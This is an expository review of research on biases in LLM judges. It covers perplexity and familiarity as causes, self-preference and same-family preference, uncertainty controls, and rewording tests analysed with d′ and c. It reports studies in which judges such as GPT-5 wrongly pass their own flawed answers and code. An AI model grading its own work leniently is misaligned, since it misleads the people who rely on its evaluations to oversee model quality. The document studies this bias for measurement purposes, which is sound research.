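Perplexity also depends on what the model is given before the text. The perplexity of a sentence on its own mostly reflects its wording and names. The perplexity of an answer, given its question, also reflects whether the model would give that answer itself. A model that can answer the question correctly will assign the correct answer a high probability, so low perplexity is as much a sign of knowledge as of exposure.

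Style is harder to remove. A correct answer may look improbable only because the judge would have phrased it differently. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) first let the judge answer the question freely. They then have another model, GPT-4.1, rewrite the dataset's right and wrong answers in the style of that reply, so that the two versions differ only in the words that carry the answer. Finally, they compute the perplexity of those words alone. If the dataset's answer is "True, True" and the judge would normally write a sentence about each statement, the rewritten answer has the full sentences, but only the words "true" and "false" count towards the score. This also removes most of the length problem. However, the method relies on automatic rewriting, and Zhou and colleagues had too many rewritten answers to check by hand.

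When a judge doesn't reveal its token probabilities, researchers often compute perplexity with another model. Models trained on similar web text will agree about which phrases are common, but they will agree less about the judge's own phrasing, so a substitute is least reliable for studying whether a judge favours its own output. A tester can try two or three substitutes on the same claims. If they rank the claims differently, none of them is a reliable measure of how familiar the claims are to the judge.

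Phrase counts come closest to measuring exposure, and they are possible for the OLMo models because the training corpus is public. But any sentence longer than a few words may have a count of zero, even if the same claim appears in the corpus many times in other words. Counting documents that mention both the subject and the answer catches paraphrases, but it also includes documents that mention the two for unrelated reasons. Neither count distinguishes a document that spreads a myth from one that debunks it.

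The popularity of names is easy to look up and works for any judge, but it measures something narrower, as the altered claim about Elizabeth II and goalkeeping showed. Page views also reflect what people wanted to read about in a given period, which may differ from what appeared most in the training data.

Asking the judge whether it knows a claim requires only the ability to prompt it. But the same judge gives both that answer and the verdict, so a judge that tends to answer "yes" will say it knows more claims and also accept more of them. Its answers and verdicts will then correlate even if familiarity has no influence on the verdict. An open question, such as "Who wrote this book?", avoids this problem but measures parametric knowledge, so it can't measure familiarity on its own.

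A sensible compromise is to choose claims by one measure and check them with another, for example by choosing on name popularity and then matching on perplexity. Claims on which the two measures disagree are worth keeping in a separate group, because the judge's scores on them show which kind of familiarity it responds to.

### The first findings

Early studies measured the perplexity or likelihood of existing claims and texts and checked whether scores followed it. In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B on two tasks that already had human ratings: turning database entries into English sentences (2,846 items) and correcting grammar (4,221 items).

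Their measure of bias has two ingredients. The likelihood score is the log probability of a text given its input. The unfairness score is the judge's rating minus the human rating, after rescaling both to the same mean and range. Across a dataset D, the bias is the rank correlation between them:

$$\mathrm{BiasScore} = \rho(\mathrm{LS}_D, \mathrm{US}_D)$$

A value of 1 would mean that the judge overrates texts in exact order of their likelihood, and 0 would mean no relation. Subtracting the human rating is important because people also tend to prefer smooth text, so a correlation between likelihood and the judge's raw scores would prove little.

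To reduce the bias, Ohi and colleagues chose the eight worked examples in the judge's prompt from the training items on which the bias was most extreme, rather than at random. These were improbable texts that the judge had underrated or probable ones that it had overrated, each shown with its human score.

| | GPT-3.5, random examples | GPT-3.5, chosen examples | Llama 2, random examples | Llama 2, chosen examples |
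|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data to text, all criteria | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Data to text, correctness only | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Grammar correction, all criteria | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Agreement with the human ratings also improved. For GPT-3.5 on the data-to-text task, the correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.58. The bias nearly disappeared in Llama 2 on that task, but most of it remained in GPT-3.5.

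Two details complicate the result. First, the researchers couldn't see the probabilities GPT-3.5 assigned to texts, so they used Llama 2's. The bias was about twice as large for GPT-3.5 as for Llama 2. If the bias came from each judge's own familiarity with a text, one would expect it to be larger for Llama 2, since the probabilities were Llama 2's. Perhaps the measure mostly reflects how conventional a text is, which both models could respond to. Second, the likelihood score adds up log probabilities without dividing by length. A text of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, scores −6.9, and a text of forty such tokens scores −27.7, although both have a perplexity of 2. A judge that overrated short texts, compared with people, would therefore appear to have a likelihood bias.

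Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, used SummEval, a collection of 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles, which experts had rated for coherence, relevance, fluency and factual consistency with the article. They grouped the summaries by GPT-4's rating and computed each group's average perplexity with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. They did the same with the experts' ratings. They called the result "familiarity bias".

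| Rating | Coherence, GPT-4 | Coherence, experts | Consistency, GPT-4 | Consistency, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 7.03 | 7.05 | 7.47 |
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 7.61 | 7.42 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 7.46 | 7.07 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 6.83 | 6.67 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.06 | 6.43 |

Perplexity drops by 2.81 between the summaries that GPT-4 rated 2 for coherence and those it rated 5, but by only 0.44 between the summaries that experts gave those ratings. The gap between GPT-4 and the experts is much smaller for consistency. The drop from 2 to 5 is 1.55 for GPT-4 and 0.99 for the experts, and the drops from 1 to 5 are almost equal. The evidence for familiarity bias is therefore weakest for consistency, the criterion closest to factual validity.

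In the same data, GPT-4's ratings also fell as the perplexity of the original article rose, while the experts' ratings did not. The articles behind summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 6.51, compared with 8.32 for those it rated 2. For the experts, the figures were 7.63 and 7.67. This result is harder to explain by quality, since a conventional source doesn't make a summary more coherent. GPT-4 may have understood unusual articles less well and rated their summaries lower as a result, which would be a lack of understanding rather than a preference for familiar text.

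### Perplexity as an explanation of self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than other evaluators do. A simple possible explanation is that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text that is predictable to them. A judge's own writing is predictable to it, so it could favour its own answers without recognizing them.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, put this explanation to the test with conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the replies of two models. Eight models judged pairs of replies in both orders. For pairs that included the judge's own reply, the researchers compared how often the judge agreed with people in two situations. When people preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 did too in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 0.945. When people preferred the other model's reply, GPT-4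 agreed in only 118 of 278 cases, or 0.425. The bias is the difference:

$$0.945 - 0.425 = 0.520$$

Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b also had a clear bias, while the remaining models were close to zero or slightly underrated themselves.

This measure is closely related to the acceptance threshold, c. Let H be the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own reply, among those where people preferred that reply, and let F be the same share among those where people preferred the other reply. For GPT-4, H is 0.945 and F is 1 − 0.425 = 0.575. The bias equals H + F − 1, which is zero exactly when c is zero, however well the judge tells good replies from bad. GPT-4's c is about −0.89, a strong lean towards its own reply. But people preferred GPT-4's reply in 88% of these pairs. A judge that could tell which reply came from the stronger model, and was otherwise unsure, would reasonably lean the same way,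 because the stronger model usually wins.

To look for the cause, Wataoka and colleagues sorted pairs of replies by their difference in perplexity and counted how often each reply won. Most judges chose the more predictable, lower-perplexity reply more often, and four of six did so more strongly than people did. The pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written either reply. They concluded that the bias comes from perplexity and has little to do with authorship.

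The data don't fully support the conclusion. OpenAI didn't provide the necessary probabilities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so the proposed cause wasn't measured in the model with the largest effect. Later Llama models supplied some of the missing evidence, since their judgments followed perplexity more than people's did, but the dataset had no human ratings of their own replies. The results for one measured judge, oasst-pythia-12b, also fit the explanation poorly. Its judgments followed perplexity more strongly than people's did, and its own replies were more predictable to it than other models' replies, yet its self-preference score was slightly negative. The examples of GPT-4's bias also mostly concerned style. In one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both gave correct lists of blue items, but GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see physical objects. People preferred GPT-3.5's plain list, while GPT-4 preferred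 its own reply.

### Comparing answers at equal perplexity

If judges prefer their own outputs because the text is predictable to them, the preference should vanish when other models' outputs are equally predictable. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using rubric grading, where the judge decides whether an answer meets one criterion at a time. In two of their three benchmarks, a program can check every criterion. IFEval gives instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench gives programming problems with tests. The third, HealthBench, has criteria about medical advice, and there the reference was a majority vote of five models.

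They looked only at criteria that an answer failed and computed how often the judge wrongly passed them. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its average error rate on answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own answers failed, or 38%, compared with an average of 1.9% for answers from unrelated models. Its ratio of about 20 was by far the largest of the twelve judges.

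For the nine judges with open weights, the researchers sorted all the answers into quarters by perplexity and recomputed the ratio within each. Few of a judge's own answers fell outside the most predictable quarter, so only that quarter gives usable estimates:

| Benchmark | Ratio in the most predictable quarter | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
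| IFEval | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |

Self-preference clearly remained on one benchmark, barely remained on another, and disappeared on the third. A quarter also covers a wide range of perplexity, so a judge's own answers may still be more predictable than the others in it, and perplexity could explain some of the remaining effect. GPT-5 was not among the nine judges, so this perplexity test, too, left out the most biased judge.

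Two other properties separated the cases better. On LiveCodeBench the ratio was 0.90 for a judge's shortest answers and 5.32 for its longest, presumably because long programs are harder to check. Pombal and colleagues also asked each judge whether it had written an answer. Among the judge's own answers, the ratio was 1.88 for those it said it had written and 0.72 for those it said it hadn't, so asking the judge detected something that perplexity missed. But a judge may be inclined to claim programs that look right to it, which it would pass anyway.

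### Preference for the family

Models from one developer share data and methods, so a judge may also favour answers from other models in its family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for 194 prompts, giving 9,312 judgments. No judge compared its own answers.

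Each comparison distributes one point between two families. The natural way to look for bias is to ask whether a judge gives its own family more than it gives the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.620 and the other families 0.460, a gap of 0.160. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others 0.501, so it looks perfectly fair. But Qwen's answers were the best in the panel and Yi's were the worst. Holding the answers fixed and changing the judge removes that difference:

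| Answers from | Support from own family's judge | Average support from the other three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

The two judges are equally biased. Gemma's judge was slightly more biased, at 0.084, and Llama's was less biased, at 0.034. This form of the calculation is better for comparing judges, because with the natural form the apparent bias was little more than a ranking of the families by ability (r = 0.95).

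The researchers then asked how much of the preference is associated with familiarity. They recorded the average log probability each judge gave to the first 400 characters of each answer. It was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for others, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. In a regression that controlled for quality, style and length, the same-family coefficient was 0.299. Adding the difference in log probability reduced it to 0.116, a drop of 61%.

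Awuni and colleagues do not conclude from this that familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Adding a variable to this type of regression can change the coefficients even without confounding. A shared cause, such as similar training data, could make an answer both more predictable to the judge and more likely to be favored. Familiarity might also be a proxy for qualities that a judge should reward. They checked quality separately with blind human ratings of a subset of pairs, and adding those ratings hardly changed the family coefficient (0.370 before, 0.382 after). However, the raters often disagreed with each other, so this check could have missed modest differences in quality.

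### When the languages differ

Zhou and colleagues asked the same kind of question about language. They took 11,478 questions from a multiple-choice exam professionally translated into 14 languages and had seven judges choose between a right and a wrong answer. The prompt told the judges to ignore the language. When one answer was in English and the other wasn't, most judges tended to prefer the English answer, whether or not it was right. The pattern was less uniform when the question was in the other language, and M-Prometheus-14B, a judge built for multilingual grading, then usually preferred the answer in the question's language.

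Most judges know English best, so low perplexity is an obvious possible explanation for a preference for English answers. But the correlation between preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. At the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus-14B chose an English answer more often when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English. When the researchers predicted preferences from perplexity, adding language as a predictor improved the predictions most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

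This is one of the better tests in the group because every question has a known answer and the researchers removed much of the effect of style from their perplexity scores. They note that the removal was imperfect and that the noise left in the scores could make language look more important than it is.

That warning applies to every study that "controls for" perplexity, and a small calculation shows how much it can matter. Suppose a judge's preferences depend on familiarity and nothing else, and that texts in one language are on average more familiar by an amount δ. The tester doesn't observe familiarity itself, only a perplexity score that also contains random noise. Within each language, let λ be the share of the variation in the score that reflects real familiarity. If β is the effect of familiarity on preference, a linear regression on both the score and the language gives the language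 a coefficient of

$$(1-\lambda)\,\beta\,\delta$$

With λ = 0.5, half of the language effect remains after the control, even though language has no effect of its own. Awuni and colleagues found that 39% of the family coefficient remained after adjustment, which is about what we would expect if familiarity explained the whole coefficient and their measure had a λ of 0.61. A value that low is plausible because their measure covered only the first 400 characters. Familiarity could therefore be the whole cause of an effect that remains after adjusting for perplexity.

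### Uncertainty as a rival explanation

All of these studies assume that the judge has a preference, but it may just be unable to tell which answer is right. Self-preference is harmful when the judge's own answer is wrong, and a model that got a question wrong is likely to be a poor judge of other answers to it. If it then votes more or less at random, it will vote for its own wrong answer about half the time.

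Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this and applied it to four earlier sets of experiments, with 37,448 pairs in all. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's answer, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own.
2. Find answers from other models that were also worse than the same reference answer, and record the probability that the judge votes for those.
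3. Subtract the second probability from the first. Whatever is left is specific to the judge's own answers.

On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The average includes some reductions of over 100%, which occurred when a judge gave its own wrong answers a lower chance of winning than other models' wrong answers. For example, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own wrong answers to mathematics problems a 28.3% chance, 2.1 percentage points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Capping these reductions at 100% would lower the average only to about 85%.

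Larger models generally kept more of their bias than small ones. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, still favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Pombal and colleagues' results for GPT-5 fit that trend. They also compared GPT-5 with individual models of similar ability, using tests that both models' code had failed, and GPT-5 still wrongly passed its own code 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's.

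Even that needn't mean the model favors answers because they are its own. A model that misreads a programming problem will write code to match its misreading. When it grades the code, it may misread the problem again and find nothing wrong. The grade would then result from the mistaken reading rather than from authorship or familiar wording. As a partial check, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only other models' answers that gave the same wrong result as the judge's own. The findings were consistent with the main ones, but the estimates were less precise.

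The more important limit here is that the control can't separate uncertainty from familiarity. It shows that a judge votes for other models' wrong answers nearly as often as for its own. Roytburg and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty, and the judges' votes were indeed about equally uncertain in both cases. But other models' wrong answers are also fluent, and probably predictable to the judge. A judge that graded by familiarity would accept them too, and the subtraction would cancel out its bias. The control isolates the effect of authorship, so the 89.6% counts against "narcissism", but it doesn't rule out that judges grade by familiarity.

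### Cues in ratings of news outlets

Another approach is to ask which words in a text go with a favourable verdict. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the homepage text of 2,302 news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the verdicts with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate outlets on criteria such as transparency and whether they correct errors. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They agreed less often on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini marked 33% of those as unreliable. Reliable outlets on the political right were the most likely to be marked unreliable.

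The models also had to list keywords that explained their verdict and words from the page that had determined it. For reliable outlets, the explanations mentioned neutral language and factual reporting, and the words from the page included "local news". For unreliable outlets, the explanations mentioned sensationalism and conspiracy, and the words from the page included "Trump", "deep state" and "fake news". A few cues dominated the lists of all three models.

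A later version in the journal PNAS, with six models, uses the term "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when surface plausibility replaces verification. On this view, models reach verdicts similar to the experts' but do so by associating words with reputations, and people who rely on these verdicts may mistake them for a check of the facts.

The thesis may well be right, but lists of keywords can't establish how a model reached its verdict. The keywords are generated text, and may describe a plausible reason instead of the real one. The cues also correlate with unreliability, so a model that understood journalism perfectly would list many of the same words. In the basic test, the models had little chance to verify anything. NewsGuard's staff look into an outlet's ownership and corrections policy, but a homepage often doesn't show these, so the models had almost nothing to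 judge by except surface features. A homepage also usually contains the outlet's name, so a model could recall the outlet's reputation from training and ignore the wording.

Changing one thing at a time would separate these possibilities. A tester could insert "deep state" into neutral headlines from a reliable outlet, or swap the names of a famous outlet and an unknown one while leaving the articles unchanged. If the verdict changed with the phrase or the name, that would be evidence about how the judge reaches its verdicts. Until such tests are run, the political asymmetry is the study's most useful result, because it shows that the shortcut, whatever it is, has a drawback that overall agreement with experts conceals.

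### Why correlation can't settle the matter

Good text is often predictable, and people's ratings also follow predictability. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected ratings of 100 stories written by people and 100 written by models on eleven aspects of creativity. An LLM judge's scores fell as its own perplexity rose on all eleven, even originality and novelty, where one might expect surprising text to score well. Human ratings showed the same tendency, but weakly, with correlations of −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration. The judge also gave the models' stories nearly perfect marks, while people saw little difference between the two sets. Since models tend to write predictable text, some of the judge's apparent preference for predictability could be a preference for other features of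 machine-written stories.

With claims instead of stories, the problem is that familiar claims are more often true. In the ordinary set of 400 claims, 80% of the familiar claims were true and 80% of the unfamiliar ones were false. The earlier judge that was right 74% of the time on every kind of claim would accept 64% of the familiar claims in this set and 36% of the unfamiliar ones. A researcher who looked only at this correlation would wrongly conclude that familiarity sways the judge. On the crossed set, the same judge would accept 50% of both familiar and unfamiliar claims.

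Subtracting the correct verdict, as Ohi and colleagues did, doesn't fix the problem with the ordinary set. The judge accepts 64% of familiar claims when it should accept 80%, and 36% of unfamiliar claims when it should accept 20%. Its random mistakes alone now make it look biased against familiar claims. This artefact is the opposite of the bias that Ohi and colleagues found, so it can't explain their result and may have made the bias look smaller than it was.

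None of these studies used a crossed design, and most measured something other than truth. Wataoka and colleagues asked which reply people liked, Awuni and colleagues which answer was better, and Tutone and colleagues which story was more creative. A preference for familiar phrasing might be harmless in those tasks, or even correct, since readers value clarity. The code tests, exam questions and mathematics problems have right answers, but the evidence that perplexity is the main cause there is mixed.

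These findings justify suspecting that familiarity affects how LLM judges grade facts, but little more. Judges often score predictable text higher than people do, and perplexity is worth recording beside every verdict. Testing whether it affects the verdict requires an experiment that changes how predictable a text is while keeping its quality the same. Awuni and colleagues describe such an experiment, but their own study did not include one.

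## Rewording a claim without changing its meaning

Rewording is the simplest way to change how predictable a text is, because the claim and the names in it stay the same. If a judge accepts one version and rejects another, the cause must be the wording or chance.

### How to run the test

1. Choose true and false claims that the judge grades well, but not perfectly, in their ordinary wording.
2. Write several versions of each claim with rising perplexity, such as a plain paraphrase, an unusual word order, a few typing errors and a translation. Make the same kinds of edit to true and false claims.
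3. Measure the perplexity of every version, because an edit that looks odd to a person may not be improbable to the model.
4. Ask at least two people whether each version still means the same as the original, without showing them the judge's verdicts.
5. Run the judge on every version, and at least twice on the original wording.
6. Compare each verdict with the verdict on the same claim in its original wording.

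Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 1,319 school mathematics problems in more common and less common words. They kept a problem only if three human annotators all agreed that the versions meant the same thing, and only 738 problems passed.

In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave their annotators a useful rule for doubtful cases: ask whether any possible evidence would support one version but not the other. By this rule, "20% better" and "approximately 20% better" are different claims. Even with the rule, one annotator saw a change of meaning in 5% of the rewrites and another in 33%.

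The repeated runs on the original wording measure how often the judge's verdicts change even when the wording doesn't. Without them, this noise would be mixed with the effect of rewording. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that rewords the judge's instructions, also describes this problem. If 12% of verdicts change after rewording and 8% change between identical runs, the wording accounts for about 4 percentage points.

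### Truth and perplexity in ten models

In October 2025, Haller and colleagues ran a large test of this kind on ten models from the Llama, OLMo, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They made the edits with automatic tools and report no human check that the edits preserved meaning. Their statements came from Azaria and Mitchell's True-False set, MMLU, TruthfulQA, and OpenBookQA, which consists of school science questions. For the last three, they made statements by joining each question to one of its candidate answers.

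They made one to five typing errors per statement, inserted stray punctuation at intervals from 25 characters down to 5, changed the word order, translated the statements by machine, or negated them. They then read out truth in three ways:

- **P(True)** comes from a prompt with six worked examples, followed by a statement and the options "(A) correct" and "(B) incorrect". The score is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B. This is the closest of the three to what an LLM judge does.
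- **The linear probe** is a logistic regression on the model's activations at the last token of the statement.
- **The non-linear probe** is a small neural network trained on the same activations.

Each readout gives a statement a score, and the researchers summarized the scores with the AUC, the area under the curve that plots accepted true claims against accepted false ones as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the evidence is normally distributed with equal spread, AUC and d′ carry the same information:

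$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here Φ, the inverse of z, converts standard deviations on a normal curve into a proportion. An AUC of 0.96 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.5, and an AUC of 0.75 to a d′ of about 0.95.

Haller and colleagues fitted a straight line to AUC against average perplexity across the versions of each dataset, and used its slope to measure robustness. A slope of zero means that rewording does not lower the AUC. For Llama 3.1 8B on the True-False set, all three readouts started with an AUC of 0.96 or higher and fell as perplexity rose. The slope was −0.64 for P(True), −0.46 for the linear probe and −0.43 for the non-linear one. The non-linear probe's AUC also fell on the other datasets, most steeply on MMLU (−1.76).

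These slopes are useful for rough comparisons but not for measuring the size of the relationship. Haller and colleagues call them standardized, but a fully standardized slope with one predictor is a correlation, which can't fall below −1, and their slopes go down to −5.30.

A correct answer to a question in its standard wording is weak evidence that the model will recognize the same fact in other words. When the researchers kept only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B got right, the AUC was higher throughout but fell just as fast (−0.67 for P(True), compared with −0.59 for all questions).

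Perplexity explains only part of the decline. Typing errors and changes to punctuation and word order reduced the AUC roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity, but translation reduced it more while barely changing perplexity. Some of that loss may come from translation errors, which only a bilingual reader could have caught.

### Does perplexity measure exposure here?

Haller and colleagues checked perplexity against OLMo's training corpus. They counted how often each six-token sequence in a statement occurs there, averaged the counts, and took the logarithm. Across the versions of the True-False set, this number correlated at −0.69 with OLMo's average perplexity. When they replaced perplexity with the counts, the AUC again fell as the wording became rarer.

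The correlation uses only 12 points, one per version of the dataset, so its 95% interval is wide, from about −0.2 to −0.9. It shows that heavily edited versions are rarer and less predictable, but it doesn't show how well perplexity ranks individual claims. A single stock phrase can also dominate the average count. A statement with one sequence that occurs 10,000 times and nine that never occur gets the same score as a statement whose ten sequences each occur 1,000 times.

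### Larger models and different topics

The effect of size depends on the readout, as the slopes for three Llama models show:

| Model | Non-linear probe, True-False | Non-linear probe, MMLU | P(True), True-False | P(True), MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −1.30 | −0.71 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −1.76 | −0.64 | −1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −5.30 | −0.37 | −0.92 |

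The largest model appears the most fragile when measured by the probe but the steadiest when measured by P(True). P(True) matters more for choosing a judge, because a judge delivers its verdict through its output. Even by P(True), though, the advantage of size doesn't hold on every dataset. On TruthfulQA, the three models' slopes were −1.29, −1.25 and −1.36.

A slope can also be flat because the AUC started near chance and had little room to fall. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of the comparison by size because its AUC started at 0.59. The same caution applies to the Gemma models, which look the most robust, because several of their linear-probe slopes are 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00. A probe that never rose above chance would produce the same result.

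Performance fell much more steeply on some topics than on others. With the non-linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC for high school world history started at 0.83 and fell with a slope of −2.04, while the AUC for sociology started at 0.80 and fell with a slope of −0.57. Topics with low perplexity, which the model had presumably seen more often, were not more robust. Haller and colleagues concluded that adding more training text on a subject may not make a model's knowledge of it more robust.

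Length is a simpler explanation for part of this pattern. The world history items average 238 words because they include long passages, while the sociology items average 22. The other steep topics, such as European history, US history and professional medicine, are also long. Long texts tend to have low perplexity, and a few typing errors barely raise it, so a given loss of AUC comes with a smaller change in perplexity and the slope looks steeper. Comparing topics only among claims of similar length would control for this effect.

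### Why negation needs its own analysis

Negating a claim keeps most of its words but reverses its truth value, so the tester has to reverse the label too. If the tester forgot, a judge with an AUC of 0.96 would appear to score 0.04. With the correct labels, a judge that scored 0.96 on the original claims but overlooked the word "not" would also score 0.04.

Haller and colleagues found that negation left both perplexity and the AUC of the non-linear probe unchanged, and took this as a sign that the model's representations are robust to it. But they retrained the probe on each version, so its AUC would stay the same even if "not" had no effect on the model's activations. The negated true statements would still form one group and the negated false statements another, and the retrained probe would learn the reversed labels. P(True), which involves no retraining, dropped noticeably.

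Retraining a probe generally makes a large difference. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained a probe on the original TruthfulQA questions and applied it, unchanged, to paraphrases. The AUC fell from almost 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59, so a probe fitted to one style of claim can't grade claims in another.

Negated claims are still worth including in a test of a judge, as a separate group. A claim and its negation give one true and one false statement with nearly the same words and perplexity, and a judge that accepts both is biased towards answering "yes".

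### Rewording exam questions

In similar experiments, models answer reworded questions instead of judging claims. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite about 100 MMLU questions from six subjects in two ways. One version paraphrased the question, and the other used indirect reference, describing the key people or things instead of naming them. Six models averaged 61.5% accuracy on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% with indirect reference.

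Results varied widely between models. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B each lost 14.6 points with indirect reference, while GPT-4o gained 0.6 and did 8.9 points better on the paraphrases. With 100 questions, the standard error of one model's change is 4 to 5 points if a fifth of its answers change, so only the largest losses are clearly distinguishable from noise. DeepSeek-R1 got 29% of the original questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in collecting its answers. The loss is 11.5 points in the breakdown by subject because its starting accuracy is higher.

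Reddy and Karmakar attribute the loss to contamination, meaning that the models had seen the test questions in training and did worse when the wording no longer matched. A web search flagged 13.8% of a sample of 513 MMLU questions as available online with their answers, which partly supports this explanation. But the losses don't follow the contamination closely. Ethics, which is in the least contaminated category (humanities), had one of the two largest losses at 19.8 points, while mathematics, which is in the most contaminated category, lost only 5.1. Indirect reference also makes a question harder, because the model first has to work out who or what the description refers to.

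The losses remain even when the meaning has been carefully checked. On the mathematics problems that passed Lu and colleagues' three annotators, each of three models was about 8 percentage points more accurate with common words than with rare ones. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 71.5% with common words and 63.6% with rare ones.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) dispute the contamination reading. They tested 13 models on paraphrases that had passed two automatic checks, and human annotators agreed with those checks on 92% to 98% of a sample. Average accuracy usually moved by less than 5 points, but individual answers changed both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. For one small model on TruthfulQA, the original answers and the majority answers across paraphrases were equally accurate but differed on 23% of questions. Memorized wording can't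 explain why a model gets the original question wrong and its paraphrase right.

That is a sound objection to explaining every change by memorization, but contamination only needs to explain why losses exceed gains. Losses do exceed gains on GSM8K, a public set of school math problems, where all 13 models scored 3 to 6 points lower on average across the wordings. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, the change ranged from −2.4 to +0.1 points. A tester can distinguish contamination from general sensitivity to wording by also rewording questions written after the model's training cutoff. Scores should fall only on the old questions if contamination is the cause, but by a similar amount on both sets if the model is sensitive to wording in general.

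### Misreading or distrust

A fall in accuracy under odd wording has at least two explanations. The judge may misread the text, as a person might misread bad handwriting. Or it may read the text correctly and treat the odd wording as a sign that the claim is false. Only the second is grading by familiarity, and d′ and c can help to tell them apart. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones in their ordinary wording:

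| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Reworded, judge misreads and guesses | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 |
| Reworded, judge distrusts odd wording | 68% | 2% | 2.52 | +0.79 |
| Reworded, judge rejects what it can't read | 54% | 6% | 1.66 | +0.73 |

Misreading lowers d′, while distrust raises c and leaves d′ almost unchanged. Haller and colleagues measured AUC, which reflects discrimination and does not depend on the threshold. The judge that distrusts odd wording would keep an AUC of about 0.96 in every version and so would count as robust under their method. The decline they found is therefore better evidence of misreading than of distrust. Distrust could still contribute, because an edit raises the perplexity of some statements more than others. If the judge counts familiarity as evidence, that unevenness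 adds noise to the scores and lowers the AUC.

Other work makes it plausible that a judge would misread a claim worded with rare words. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) asked models whether sentences were grammatical, which doesn't depend on whether they are true. For one type of passive sentence, accuracy was 91.4% with common words and 76.2% with the rarest.

The last row of the table is the difficult case, since a judge that says "no" whenever it is lost also raises c. Four kinds of control item help:

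- **The reversed question.** Ask "Is this claim false?" about the same versions. A judge that says "no" when lost will now say "no" more often, while one that distrusts odd wording will say "yes" more often.
- **A comprehension check.** In a separate run, ask the judge to restate each version in plain words, and repeat the analysis on the claims it restates correctly. If c is still higher for the odd versions, misreading is an unlikely cause.
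- **Paraphrases with no rise in perplexity.** If these change the verdicts as much as the odd versions do, the judge is sensitive to any change of wording, not to unfamiliarity.
- **Harmless additions.** *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that inserting filler words had little effect on accuracy, while typing errors consistently reduced it. Filler makes a text unusual without damaging any word, so a rise in c with filler points to distrust.

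Some evidence suggests that c and d′ behave in language models as this analysis requires. In *Represented but misread* (2026), attempts to bias the models' answers reliably moved c in all 14 comparisons where acceptance rates stayed away from 0% and 100%, and moved d′ in only 3. In the other 58 comparisons, at least one rate was too close to 0% or 100%, so the claims in a rewording test shouldn't be too easy.

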